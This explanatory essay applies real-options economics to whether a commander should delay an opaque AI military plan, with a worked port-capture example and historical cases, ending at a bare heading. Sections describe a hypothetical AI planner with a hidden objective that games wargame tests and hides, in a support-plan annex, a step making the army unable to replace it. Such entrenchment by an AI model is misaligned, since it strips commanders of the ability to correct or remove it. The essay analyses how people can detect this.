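# Whether to wait before carrying out a military plan that an AI cannot explain

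## Military plans from AI systems that commanders cannot check

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find targets, to match weapons to them and, increasingly, to help draft plans for whole operations. Staff officers can check most of what these systems produce, such as a vehicle marked in a satellite image or a list of aircraft within range. A harder case is an opaque plan, one whose reasons the people who must order it can neither follow nor check in the time they have. The commander cannot tell whether such a plan is sound, or rule out that it serves a hidden objective, an aim that the users did not give the AI planner and that it pursues without disclosing.

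A commander who cannot check an AI's plan can carry it out at once, reject it, or wait for more evidence about the AI. Economists have studied decisions like this since the 1970s, mostly for projects such as dams and mines, where a government or firm can build now or learn more first. Their reasoning applies to war because sinking a ship or losing a battle is also irreversible.

### What a military plan contains

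*Joint Planning*, the US armed forces' planning manual, defines planning as working out how, when and where to use military capabilities to reach objectives at an acceptable level of risk. It has seven steps. The staff starts the process, analyses the mission, develops several courses of action, tests them in wargames and compares them. The commander then approves one, and the staff writes it up as a plan or order. Along the way, the staff estimates each option's casualties and other losses, and its chance of success.

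A finished military plan is large. Under NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026), a main plan has annexes and may come with separate support plans for deployment, communications, supply and medical care. The approving authority approves the support plans together with the main plan. Planners divide the operation into phases, prepare alternative branches, and set decision points, when the commander must continue, change or stop the operation. They keep revising the plan after the order is issued. NATO also lists questions that a commander should be able to answer, including which sequence of actions is most likely to create the conditions for success. A commander with an opaque plan can state its sequence of actions but cannot explain why that sequence is the most likely to work.

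### AI in planning and targeting by late 2026

The main American system is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It puts satellite images, drone video, intercepted signals and the positions of friendly forces on one map. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, computer-vision models mark possible targets, human analysts review the marks, an algorithm ranks the aircraft or guns that could strike, and an operator orders the strike and watches the result. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. Large language models, added later, answer analysts' questions, look for patterns across thousands of detections and help develop possible courses of action.

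The 2026 war with Iran was the largest test so far. American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours (Bloomberg, *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations*, 2026) and 13,000 in 38 days, according to the Pentagon's AI chief (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). It is less clear how many of these targets came from AI. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) says that Central Command used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'* says that AI suggested hundreds. Both draw on the Washington Post. On either count, the AI supplied targets, which a person could in principle inspect one by one, and a list of targets is only one part of a campaign plan.

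Harper reports that Maven grew from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps widened its access again on 1 October. In June the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a set of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf). The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* promises that the agents will scan intelligence continuously and give commanders options "within seconds", and states that they do not select or strike targets themselves. The project's official scope runs from campaign planning to the strike. Its performance is harder to judge because, as Kane and Chaudhry note, the department missed its own July deadline for first demonstrations of this and its other priority AI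 projects.

Work on whole campaigns is at an earlier stage. Defense One (2025) reported in March on a contract for Thunderforge, a system that combines language models with simulated wargames to help the American commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe develop campaigns and allocate resources. SpaceWar reported that US Space Command held a meeting on using AI to help write its 2026 campaign order, with people still responsible for the decisions. The most detailed account is *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It’s Not*, by Denzel (2026), a Marine planner at US Forces Japan. Planners there used Claude inside Maven to draft competing descriptions of the headquarters' purpose. Each draft was orderly but failed in a different place, usually by putting one of the command's roles above the others. After seeing these failures, the planners advised the commander to accept three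 separate roles instead of forcing them into one scheme.

None of these accounts describes a commander who ordered a campaign that nobody on the staff could explain. Such a case is becoming more likely, though, for two reasons. First, even a simple plan is opaque to an officer who has only seconds to approve it. Second, new AI planning systems arrive faster than anyone can examine them. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy requires it to adopt leading models within 30 days of their release, and on 1 May it increased the number of suppliers of such models on its most secret networks from one to eight. Kane and Chaudhry find no matching growth in its capacity to evaluate the models.

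### Hill and Blair's argument

In *Alien Oracles* (2025), Andrew Hill, who holds a chair at the US Army War College, and Dustin Blair, an Army officer, argue that the best military plans may be ones that nobody can explain. They expect advanced AI to out-think human strategists in some complex domains, because it can search far more possibilities and can learn by playing against itself, free of human habit. They then argue that the more creative a machine's strategy is, the less a human commander will understand of it at first. Their main example is a move that AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which Go masters at first dismissed as a mistake but which turned out to be pivotal.

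They think better explanations will not enable commanders to check these plans. An AI system can give a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it computed the plan, and officers under wartime pressure have no time to check whether the explanation is accurate.

Hill and Blair use the Vicksburg campaign of 1863 as their historical example. The Union general Ulysses S. Grant proposed to leave his army's supply depots behind, march between two enemy forces and take the city from the rear. Military orthodoxy called for secure supply lines and concentrated force, and Grant's subordinate William Tecumseh Sherman expected a disaster. Sherman obeyed anyway, and Vicksburg fell. Hill and Blair suggest that commanders who work with advanced AI will face a similar choice. They can act on advice they do not understand, or refuse it and risk defeat by an enemy who accepts such advice. Hill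 had raised the problem before, at a War College conference described in Breaking Defense's *How AI Could Change The Art Of War*, where one participant asked when an officer should stop trying to understand the machine and "hit the I-believe button".

Vicksburg and the AlphaGo move show that a staff that accepts only plans it can explain will reject any brilliant plan it cannot explain, but not that an incomprehensible plan is likely to be brilliant. Both are famous because they worked, and baffling moves that lost are less often remembered. Go also has fixed rules and a final score, so AlphaGo could practise under the exact conditions of the match and the masters could soon see that they had been wrong. War has no such rules or score. Hill and Blair accept that trust needs some other basis, and propose cross-checking several independently built AIs.

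### Plans that look better than they are

Critics of AI planning worry about bad plans that look good, whereas the plan at Vicksburg was good but looked bad. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, doubt that commanders will soon carry out valid strategies they cannot understand, and cite a July 2025 wargame at the Army War College as evidence. Early in the game, one team asked Donovan, a planning assistant that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o, for a solution. The plan looked valid but ignored limits on resources. The team discovered the flaw half an hour into play, and even then one member deferred to Donovan because it had "said it was okay". The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

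Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and GPT-4o is far behind the models of late 2026, so the faulty plan is weak evidence of what current systems can do. The players' behavior is a better guide to the future. They started from the AI's first answer and found it hard to move away from it, and a stronger model that is right more often would give them less practice in doubting its answers.

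Denzel's objection would apply even to a much better model. The central task of campaign planning is to decide which objective takes priority when the force cannot achieve them all. Language models produce balanced documents that look complete even though nobody has made that decision, and Denzel has watched staffs treat them as though somebody had. In Denzel's view, no analysis can make the choice, because priority comes from a commander's authority, not from the data. That last claim is disputable, because a capable AI system could rank the objectives, and might rank them well. But the AI would then have set the priority instead of the commander, who would have no way to notice this in an opaque plan.

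### Error and hidden objectives

Hill and Blair and their critics are mostly arguing about error, the chance that the machine's plan is mistaken. Sherman's doubts about Grant's plan were also about error, since he had no reason to doubt that Grant wanted the city to fall. Even error is hard to detect. If a model labels an object as a tank, an operator can check the label against the sensor data. But as Pfaff (2026) points out in *Fighting with Data*, there is nothing yet to compare a proposed course of action with. The outcome may not settle the matter either, because the best available plan may still fail, and a successful plan may rest on patterns in the data that held by coincidence.

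A plan with no military mistakes can still have a different fault, a hidden objective. Suppose an AI system plans the capture of a port. The port falls on schedule with few losses, and the operation succeeds by every measure written into the plan. But one of the support plans, which headquarters approved along with the rest, has moved the army's supply and communications onto systems that the same AI runs, and the army can no longer replace the AI without halting the war.

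The two faults also respond differently to scrutiny. An error stays the same whether or not anyone looks for it, so wargames, better data and new reviewers tend to expose it. A planner with a hidden objective has a reason to make its plan do well in the commander's tests, because a rejected plan would not advance that objective. A capable planner would therefore be expected to score well in a wargame whether or not it had a hidden objective. If a high score is equally likely in both cases, it should not change the commander's credence, the probability the commander assigns to a hidden objective.

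A poor score is mainly evidence that the plan is bad. To learn about the AI planner's motives, a commander needs evidence about the planner itself, such as how it behaved in other tasks or how it arrived at the plan, and that takes time to gather.

### Executing, rejecting and waiting

In Hill and Blair's dilemma, the commander can either accept the machine's advice or refuse it. Executing the plan at once secures its military gain as early as possible but takes on both risks in full. Rejecting it means using the fallback plan, which commanders understand and would otherwise have followed. This removes the danger from the AI's motives but gives up whatever advantage the AI had found. A third option is to wait, neither ordering the plan nor discarding it, and use the time to examine the AI.

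Whether waiting is sensible depends first on whether the plan's steps are irreversible. An irreversible step is one that nobody can undo, or that would take great effort or a long time to undo. Killing people is irreversible, and so is showing the enemy a secret weapon, but driving a reserve brigade to another town usually is not. If a commander could easily undo every step of a plan, there would be little reason to wait, because the force could begin, watch what happened and return to where it started.

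When a plan includes irreversible steps, there is value in being able to execute it later. Economists call this a real option, which is the ability, without the obligation, to take an action that cannot be undone at a later time, when more is known. For example, a company with an undrilled oil field can drill next year if the price rises and leave the oil in the ground if it falls. Similarly, a commander who has an AI's plan on Monday can order it on Thursday if the AI passes its examination, and drop it if not. Executing the plan on Monday gives up that choice, so doing so must look better, on average, than both the fallback and waiting until Thursday to choose.

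Part of the benefit of waiting is quasi-option value, the value of being able to use information that arrives during a delay, before an irreversible step. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher set out the idea in 1974 for decisions about developing land. Once a dam has flooded a valley, research into what the valley was worth comes too late to help. A commander who cares only about average results has as much reason to count this value as a cautious one. But if the commander would attack whatever the examiners reported by Thursday, their report has no value for this decision.

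Delay can shrink the military gain, close an opportunity or let the enemy move first. These losses can be as permanent as those from any attack. An enemy may barely guard a river crossing tonight but fortify it by tomorrow, and learning later that the AI planned in good faith will not reopen the crossing. The irreversibility of an attack is therefore not enough reason to wait. The commander has to ask what examiners could learn before the plan is due to be carried out, whether it could change the order, and what the enemy could do in the meantime.

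## Comparing execution now with waiting

A commander with a plan that an AI cannot explain has to compare the plan's expected value if the order goes out today, its expected value after a delay in which nobody learns anything, and its expected value after a delay that provides information about the AI planner. An expected value is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Economists first worked out this comparison for decisions about whether to develop wild land.

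### The rule for developing land

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and an article by the economist Claude Henry from the same year showed that the prospect of learning more is a reason to delay a permanent change. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) later explained how this idea relates to the ordinary value of information. *Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) gives a derivation that needs little mathematics.

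They imagine a government that can develop a tract of wild land in either of two periods. Development is permanent. The government knows what the land will yield in the first period, developed or wild, but not what it will yield in the second. Benefits rise in proportion to the area developed, so the best choice is always to develop all of the land or none.

Write B₁(1) for the first-period benefit of developed land and B₁(0) for that of wild land. The second-period benefits, B₂(1, θ) and B₂(0, θ), also depend on an unknown, θ, such as whether some plant on the land turns out to be useful. E[ ] stands for an expected value, and max{ } for the larger of two amounts. If the government develops at once, it gets:

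Value of developing now = B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)]

Whatever the government later discovers about θ makes no difference to this amount, because it has nothing left to decide. If it leaves the land wild for now but expects no news, it can still choose in the second period, though only on the averages it already has:

Value of waiting without learning = B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}

If it will know θ before the second period begins, it can pick the better use in each case:

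Value of waiting with learning = B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}]

The last two formulas differ only in the order of E and max. Suppose that in the second period wild land will be worth either 10 or 0, with equal probability, and developed land will be worth 6 for certain. A government that doesn't learn which value the wild land will have compares an average of 5 with 6, so it develops the land and gets 6. If it learns the value first, it keeps the land wild when that is worth 10 and develops it otherwise, getting 10 or 6 with equal probability, an average of 8. The difference of 2 is the quasi-option value. It can't be negative, because the government can ignore what it learns.

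The government should therefore develop now only if that is worth more than waiting and learning. Analysts who replace every unknown with its average instead compare developing now with waiting and learning nothing, so they recommend development too often. Fisher (1997) admits to making the same mistake in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*.

Fisher and Hanemann applied the rule to a mountain tract in the Mexican state of Jalisco, home to a wild perennial relative of corn. Breeders might one day get a cheaper crop from the plant, but only if the tract stayed wild. Using partly invented figures, they put the expected future benefits of development at $3.111 billion and those of preservation at $0.763 billion. The quasi-option value was still $0.328 billion, so the government should begin development at once only if its benefits in the first period exceeded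 those of preservation by more than that amount.

The argument for waiting holds even if the commander is not cautious, but it assumes that the commander can learn about the AI planner without starting the operation. Examiners can study the planner without executing its plan, just as botanists can study a plant without destroying its habitat. If the commander could learn about the planner only by starting the operation, the argument would be much weaker.

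The proof also covers only all-or-nothing choices. Economists have argued since 1980 about whether the rule holds when a decision-maker can choose how much to do. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) discusses a firm that buys machines before it learns the price of its product and hires workers afterwards. Expecting to learn the price may lead the firm to buy more machines now rather than fewer, depending partly on how easily workers can replace machines. Earlier writers took such cases to show that the rule often fails. Narain and colleagues define flexibility more broadly and conclude that the real exceptions are few and probably unimportant in practice. This dispute does not affect a commander who must order a plan whole or not at all.

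### A plan to capture a port

Suppose the AI's plan to capture a port is opaque, and the commander thinks there is a 5% chance that it serves a hidden objective. If the AI has no hidden objective, the plan is worth 100 more than the fallback plan on average, after accounting for ordinary luck in battle and the chance that the AI has made a mistake. If the AI does have one, the result is 900 worse than the fallback, perhaps because the army can no longer fight without the AI or replace it.

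The staff can delay the plan while examiners test the AI. By the time they report, the enemy will have strengthened the port, reducing the gain from a sound plan by a fifth, to 80. Waiting does not reduce the loss of 900. The test catches 60% of planners with hidden objectives and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones.

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Fallback plan | 0 |
| Gain from executing now if the planner is sound | 100 |
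| Loss if the planner has a hidden objective | 900 |
| Credence in a hidden objective | 5% |
| Cost of delay | 20% of the gain |
| Catch rate | 60% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% |

These numbers are invented, and the unit could be anything the commander cares about. The result depends on the ratios between them, especially the loss being nine times the gain. The example also assumes that the fallback plan is as good after the delay as before it.

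Executing the plan at once is worth:

0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 900 = 95 − 45 = 50

Since 50 is more than 0, a commander who had to choose on the spot between the AI's plan and the fallback should order the AI's plan. If the commander waits but cannot run the test, the gain falls and the danger stays the same:

0.95 × 80 − 0.05 × 900 = 76 − 45 = 31

The commander should not wait on these terms, because the plan is still better than the fallback and he or she would execute it anyway, but late, and be 19 worse off than by executing it at once.

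Suppose that of 1,000 planners like this one, 950 are sound and 50 have hidden objectives. The test flags 95 of the sound planners and 30 of those with hidden objectives. Of the 875 it clears, 20 have hidden objectives, so a clear result lowers the commander's credence that the planner has hidden objectives from 5% to about 2.3%. Of the 125 it flags, 30 have them, so a flag raises that credence to 24%.

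A commander who executes after a clear result and turns to the fallback after a flag gets, on average:

0.855 × 80 − 0.020 × 900 = 68.4 − 18 = 50.4

Waiting is therefore worth 50.4 with the test and 31 without it, so the quasi-option value is 19.4. The flagged cases alone give the same figure, because executing the plans of flagged planners would contribute 0.095 × 80 − 0.030 × 900 = −19.4 to the average, and the commander avoids that loss by rejecting them.

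The test is worth 19.4 and the commander gives up 19 by not acting now, so waiting is better by 0.4. A slightly larger loss from delay or a slightly worse test would reverse that result.

The policy is uncomfortable to carry out because 95 of every 125 planners that the test flags are sound, so about three in four of the plans the commander drops are good. Dropping flagged plans is still right, because the plan from each of the other 30 would have caused a loss of 900. Waiting doesn't remove the danger either, since two in five planners with hidden objectives pass the test, and the commander then orders their plans with more confidence than before.

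### Two different option values

Quasi-option value and option value have similar names but measure different gains. Arrow and Fisher's quasi-option value is the gain from learning, given that the decision-maker has already decided to wait. The option value in Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book on investment is the net gain from being free to wait at all. It equals the best result available to someone who can act now or later, minus the best result available to someone who must act now or never. In the port example that is 50.4 − 50, or 0.4.

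Fisher argued in 1997 that the two quantities were equivalent. Mensink and Requate found flaws in his proof in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent* (2005). They split the Dixit–Pindyck value into the quasi-option value, which is the value of new information, and the value of postponement, which is what the decision-maker would gain or lose by waiting if no news came. For the port these are 19.4 and −19. Aslaksen and Synnestvedt traced the disagreement to different starting points in *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?* (2004). The two values can be equal when a decision-maker who expected no news would still wait, but they differ when that person would act at once, as the commander would at 5%.

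Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, a working paper that appeared in a journal the next year as *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, worked out the general relation. Traeger starts from net present value, the value of acting now compared with never acting, which is 50 for the port. He adds a simple option value, the value of being able to act later without any news, compared with never acting. That is 31. His rule is to act now only if:

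net present value > quasi-option value + simple option value

For the port, the right-hand side is 19.4 + 31 = 50.4, which is more than the plan's value of 50, so the commander should wait. The plan would still be worth 31 after the delay, so waiting loses only 19, and this is the figure to compare with the quasi-option value of 19.4. A staff officer who compared 19.4 with the full 50 would wrongly conclude that the test was not worth waiting for.

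*Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) reworks an example from Dixit and Pindyck's book that shows the difference just as plainly. A factory costs 1,600 to build and makes one widget per period. A widget sells for 200 now, and from the next period on it will sell for either 100 or 300, with equal probability. At 10% interest, building now is worth 600. Committing now to building one period later is worth 545, while waiting and building only if the price rises is worth 773. The quasi-option value is 773 minus 545, or about 227 before rounding, and the Dixit–Pindyck value is 773 minus 600, or 173. Both lead to the decision to wait.

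The Dixit–Pindyck value, which is the value of being free to wait, can also exceed the value of the information alone. If reinforcements were on their way to the port, for example, the plan might be worth more next week than today even if nobody learned anything about the AI.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its manual on cost-benefit analysis, adds to the confusion by citing Traeger's distinction but then defining quasi-option value as the value of waiting minus the better of the two immediate choices. By that definition the port's quasi-option value would be 0.4, not 19.4. The 2015 finance paper prefers the Dixit–Pindyck value for practical work, and that value does give a simpler decision rule, which is to wait if it is positive. Traeger agrees about the rule but points out that the quasi-option value, used together with the simple option value, shows the gain from learning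 and the loss from delay separately. A commander needs to see them separately because different people can work on each. Examiners can improve the test, while the intelligence staff can find out how quickly the enemy is digging in.

### The credences at which waiting is best

The commander's 5% is a judgement, and another officer might say 2% or 15%. With p for the credence and the other inputs unchanged, the values become:

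Execute now = 100(1 − p) − 900p = 100 − 1,000p

Wait, then execute only if the test clears the planner = 0.9 × 80(1 − p) − 0.4 × 900p = 72 − 432p

Reject = 0

Waiting is better than immediate execution when 72 − 432p is more than 100 − 1,000p, or when p is above 28/568 (about 4.9%). It is better than rejection when 72 − 432p is more than 0, or when p is below 72/432 (about 16.7%). The commander should therefore execute at once if p is below 4.9%, wait if it is between 4.9% and 16.7%, and reject the plan if it is above 16.7%.

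| Credence | Execute now | Wait, no test | Wait, with test | Quasi-option value | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 70.2 | 70.2 | 0 | Execute |
| 2% | 80 | 60.4 | 63.4 | 3.0 | Execute |
| 5% | 50 | 31 | 50.4 | 19.4 | Wait |
| 8% | 20 | 1.6 | 37.4 | 35.8 | Wait |
| 12% | −20 | 0 | 20.2 | 20.2 | Wait |
| 15% | −50 | 0 | 7.2 | 7.2 | Wait |
| 20% | −100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Reject |

A zero in either waiting column means the commander would use the fallback after the delay. That happens in every row from 12% upwards without a test, but only in the 20% row with the test, where the commander would drop the plan even after a clear result.

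If waiting were impossible, the commander would execute the plan at any credence below 10% and reject it at any credence above that. When waiting is possible, it is the better choice for some credences on both sides of 10%. At 8%, the commander waits even though attacking now is better than the fallback. At 12%, the commander waits instead of rejecting the plan, because a clear result would lower the credence to about 5.7%, which is low enough to execute even a weakened plan. An officer who wants to test the plan first is therefore not always more cautious than one who doesn't.

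The base case of 5% lies just inside the lower edge of the band, so the margin was only 0.4. The margin grows towards the middle and is largest at 10%, where executing now and rejecting are equally good and waiting is worth 28.8 more than either. Such decisions generally follow this pattern. The 2015 finance paper describes a graph of quasi-option value as tent-shaped, low where the right choice is obvious and highest where it is least clear. For the port, quasi-option value rises from zero at about 1.5%, peaks at about 8.2% and returns to zero at 16.7%.

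Even if the test caught every planner with a hidden objective and never flagged a sound one, executing at once would be better than waiting at credences below about 2.2%. Waiting would be worth 80(1 − p). At such low credences, the certain loss of a fifth of the gain would outweigh the risk that the planner has a hidden objective.

### When information is worth nothing

A single threshold determines the edges of the tent. After the delay, executing a sound plan gains 80 and executing a bad one still loses 900, so the commander should execute only if the credence that the plan is bad is then below 80/980, or about 8.2%. The test is useful when one result would put the credence below this threshold and the other would put it above. With a starting credence of 5%, the test is useful because a clear result lowers the credence to 2.3% and a flag raises it to 24%.

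If the credence starts at 1%, a flag raises it to only about 5.7%, and the commander would order the attack anyway. If it starts at 20%, a clear result lowers it to 10%, which is still too high, so the commander would use the fallback even though the AI had passed. In both cases the examiners learn something true and relevant about the planner, but the delay is wasted for this order because the result doesn't change the commander's decision.

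At 2%, the test could change the order, but it is worth only 3, while the commander gives up 19.6 by not acting now. A staff that asks only whether a test would be informative will therefore wait too often.

A test is also no help if its results do not distinguish the two kinds of planner, as with a wargame that both would be expected to pass. Waiting for such a wargame has the same value, 31, as waiting without a test. The OECD's manual says more generally that delay gains nothing when the ignorance cannot be resolved.

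The commander's freedom of action matters as much as the quality of the test. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a real-options model of how firms adopt AI, repeats a warning from earlier management research that not every decision made in steps is a real option. There must be a meaningful decision at the end, a credible right to act later, and a limit on the possible loss. A military delay can fail any of these conditions. A government may have promised an ally that the attack will begin on Thursday, which makes the examination a formality. Ships may have to leave before the examiners report, so waiting amounts to rejecting the plan. Or the enemy may strike first and make even the fallback plan worse, and the commander could then lose far more than the 20 allowed for in the example.

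### Trusting an AI that may be misaligned

One could object that the commander is worrying too much about the planner's motives, since people often delegate to others whose interests differ from their own. Investors use advisers whose fees they would rather not pay, and patients rely on doctors who spend less time on their case than they would like. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) start from such examples and ask how closely an AI's aims must match its user's before the user should let it decide.

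The answer depends on how much the user delegates. For an AI that shares the user's aims and may differ only in its beliefs, Herrmann and colleagues rely on a theorem from *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021). Under this theorem, a user should be willing to delegate every possible decision to the AI if and only if the user totally trusts it. Total trust means that for any quantity and any threshold, if the user learned that the AI expected the quantity to be at least that high, the user would expect the same. For example, if a commander who totally trusts the AI learned that it expected at least 500 enemy soldiers in the port, the commander would also expect at least 500.

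Herrmann and colleagues then prove a second theorem, for an AI whose aims as well as beliefs may differ from the user's. Suppose the user learned exactly what the AI believes and wants. The user could trust it with any decision only if the AI shared every preference the user then has between two actions. This must hold for every set of beliefs and aims that the user thinks the AI might have.

The proof shows why the condition is so strict. Suppose that in one possible case the AI would prefer action B and the fully informed user would prefer action A. Then someone could construct two options that lead to A and B in that case and are identical in every other case. The AI would pick the option that leads to B, and the user would have done better to choose alone. Since "any decision" includes this one, a single disagreement is enough to violate the condition. A commander who gives even 0.1%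 credence to a hidden objective therefore cannot meet it, if that objective would lead the AI to make at least one choice the commander would reject.

A commander deciding on one plan needs much less, because nobody will present the commander with every possible decision. Herrmann and colleagues illustrate this with a bet on rain. The user thinks rain is 50% likely, and believes that the AI will say 60% if it is going to rain and 40% if it is not. The bet pays 1 − x if it rains and costs x if it does not, and the user does not know x in advance. For some values of x, the AI takes the bet exactly when it is going to rain, and for all others it does what the user would have done. Delegating is therefore never worse on average. But a user who heard the AI's forecast could still disagree with its choice. If x is 0.9 and the AI says 60%, the user would know that rain was coming and want the bet,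 but the AI would turn it down.

For a limited range of decisions, whether to delegate depends on expected value, and an AI's better information may or may not outweigh a difference in aims. In another of the paper's examples, Alice can open a box that holds −5, 3 or 8, and she gets 2 on average if she always opens it. Bob can rule out one of the three values before deciding whether to open the box, but he values each result at either 4 more or 3 less than Alice does. If Alice lets Bob decide, her average falls to about 1.9, so his extra knowledge does not quite make up for his different aims.

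Herrmann and colleagues add a third factor, "reach", which is the set of options that an AI can find and its user cannot. This is the strongest reason to execute an opaque plan. If the AI has found a way into the port that no staff would have thought of, its worst plan might conceivably be better than the staff's best, and then even a hostile planner would be worth following. But reach can also make matters worse, because an AI that can find ways to take a port that the staff would miss can also hide something in an annex where they would miss it.

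The port example fits this framework. At a credence of 5%, the commander cannot trust the AI with every possible decision, but executing this plan is worth 50 more than the fallback. Herrmann and colleagues are right that some misalignment, or some chance of it, need not rule out delegation. A commander who insisted on proof that the AI had good motives would reject many plans worth executing.

A campaign plan, unlike a bet on rain, involves many decisions. Whoever approves it also approves its support plans and branches, and a planner with a hidden objective would choose where in all this material to depart from the commander's wishes. The figure of 900 has to cover the worst that such a planner could plausibly include, which is hard to estimate when nobody understands the plan. A standing order to execute whatever the AI proposes would be even harder to justify, because it comes close to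 trusting the AI with any decision.

The other difficulty is that Herrmann and colleagues compare delegating with not delegating, and leave sequential decisions to future work. The option to wait can change the answer even where they would approve of delegating. At a credence of 8%, executing the plan today is worth 20 more than the fallback, so delegating is better than refusing. Waiting for the test is worth 37.4 more than the fallback, so a commander who delegated today would give up 17.4 on average.

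## Sorting the plan's steps by whether they can be undone

In the port example, none of the loss of 900 could be recovered once the commander had carried out the plan of an AI with a hidden objective. In a real plan, only some of the damage would be permanent. A staff that cannot follow an AI's reasoning can usually still read the plan's orders for each unit and ask how hard each step would be to undo. From the answers, the staff can see how much of the loss a delay would protect against. If the army could repair most of the damage later, the case for waiting is weaker.

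### Recall, restoration and reaction

The staff should ask three questions about each step. Can the commander recall it before it takes effect? Can anyone restore the earlier state, and if so, what would that require and how soon could it be done? Will the step provoke others into moves they cannot take back?

All three answers depend on time. An order to recall a unit has to arrive before the unit acts, so a step that could normally be recalled may not be if the radios fail. Restoration has to be finished before whatever was lost is needed again. If engineers need a month to rebuild a bridge, its loss is temporary for an army that will use it in spring, but effectively permanent for one that must retreat across it next week. Reactions can outlast the step that caused them. A general can withdraw a division from a border, but the neighbouring country that called up reserves in response may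 not send them home.

Waiting can also lose opportunities for good, but these questions cover only what the plan itself does.

### Strikes, jamming and secret exploits

Nobody can call back a ballistic missile after launch. A bomber crew can turn back until it releases its weapons, which may be hours after take-off. Operators can redirect some weapons in flight, such as newer Tomahawk cruise missiles. Once any of these weapons hits, nobody can undo the deaths it causes.

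Whether forces can be recalled also depends on details that are easy to miss. If a plan orders bombers to keep their radios off from take-off, they are as hard to stop as missiles because they cannot receive a recall message. That order might be one line in a communications annex.

In space, jamming a satellite's signal is among the most reversible hostile acts. The signal returns when the operator switches off the jammer, although the enemy may have learned how the jammer works. Destroying the satellite is far more permanent. When China destroyed one of its own weather satellites in 2007, it left more than 3,000 pieces of debris large enough to track. Many stayed in orbit for years and endangered other countries' satellites as well as China's.

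A cyberattack has two effects to sort. One is the damage to the victim, which the victim can sometimes repair. In February 2022, Russian hackers disabled modems on the Viasat satellite network, which Ukraine's forces used, and the company had to ship tens of thousands of replacements. The other is that the attacker may lose an exploit, a way of using a software flaw that the software's maker does not know about. After researchers discovered Stuxnet, a program that had damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, Microsoft fixed the Windows flaws that the program used. An attacker who uses an exploit may therefore never be able to use it again, and a factory cannot replace it as it could a missile.

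### Threats and crossed thresholds

Some steps change what each side expects of the other, such as the first strike on an enemy's home territory or the first use of a kind of weapon that both sides had avoided. A side that takes such a step can later stop, but it cannot make the enemy forget that it was willing to go that far.

An ultimatum is easy to issue, but when the deadline passes, the government must either carry out the threat or visibly back down. A private warning is easier to back away from. In *Cutting Losses in Wars of Choice*, the political scientist Stephen Walt describes how leaders make it harder for themselves to retreat. To win support for a war, they tell the public that the enemy is evil and that the country's credibility is at stake. If they later want to leave, they seem to be inviting the disaster they warned about. President Lyndon Johnson believed that losing South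 Vietnam would start a national debate that would wreck his presidency. Mikhail Gorbachev had serious doubts about the Soviet war in Afghanistan when he took office, but felt he had to give the army another year to show results.

In both wars the troops could physically have gone home at any time. For commitments like these, the staff should ask both whether the government could reverse the step and whether it would. Walt also argues that leaders tend to exaggerate the dangers of getting out, so a reversal does political damage, but often less than leaders expect.

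### Blockade or air strike in the Cuban missile crisis

On 16 October 1962, President John F. Kennedy learned that an American spy plane had photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. He and his advisers spent most of the following week weighing two responses. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted a large air strike, possibly followed by an invasion. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, favoured a naval blockade. Kennedy chose the blockade but called it a "quarantine" because a blockade is an act of war.

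The air strike was the harder of the two to undo. Pilots could turn back before dropping their bombs, but once dropped, the bombs would have killed Soviet soldiers. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would then have been under heavy pressure to retaliate, perhaps against West Berlin or the American missiles in Turkey. The strike would also have left some missiles intact. Kennedy's military advisers told him on 21 October that they could destroy at most 90% of the missiles they knew about. They did not know that the Soviet force in Cuba had short-range nuclear weapons it could use against an invasion, which Americans learned only decades later.

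The blockade took effect on 24 October, and Kennedy could adjust it ship by ship. The navy let a Soviet tanker through on 25 October. The next day it boarded a freighter, found no weapons and let it proceed. Soviet ships carrying military cargo had already turned back. On 28 October, Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles, and on 20 November Kennedy ended the blockade with an order. Throughout the blockade he could still have ordered the air strike, but if he had begun with the strike, he could not have undone it and imposed a blockade instead.

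The blockade did nothing about the missiles already in Cuba. Soviet crews kept working, and by 27 October most of the medium-range missiles were ready to fire, so a later air strike would have been more dangerous than an early one.

The blockade was the more reversible choice, but it still came close to provoking something irreversible. On 27 October, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts its captain considered firing the torpedo, which Kennedy could not have undone by recalling his ships.

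### German mobilisation on 1 August 1914

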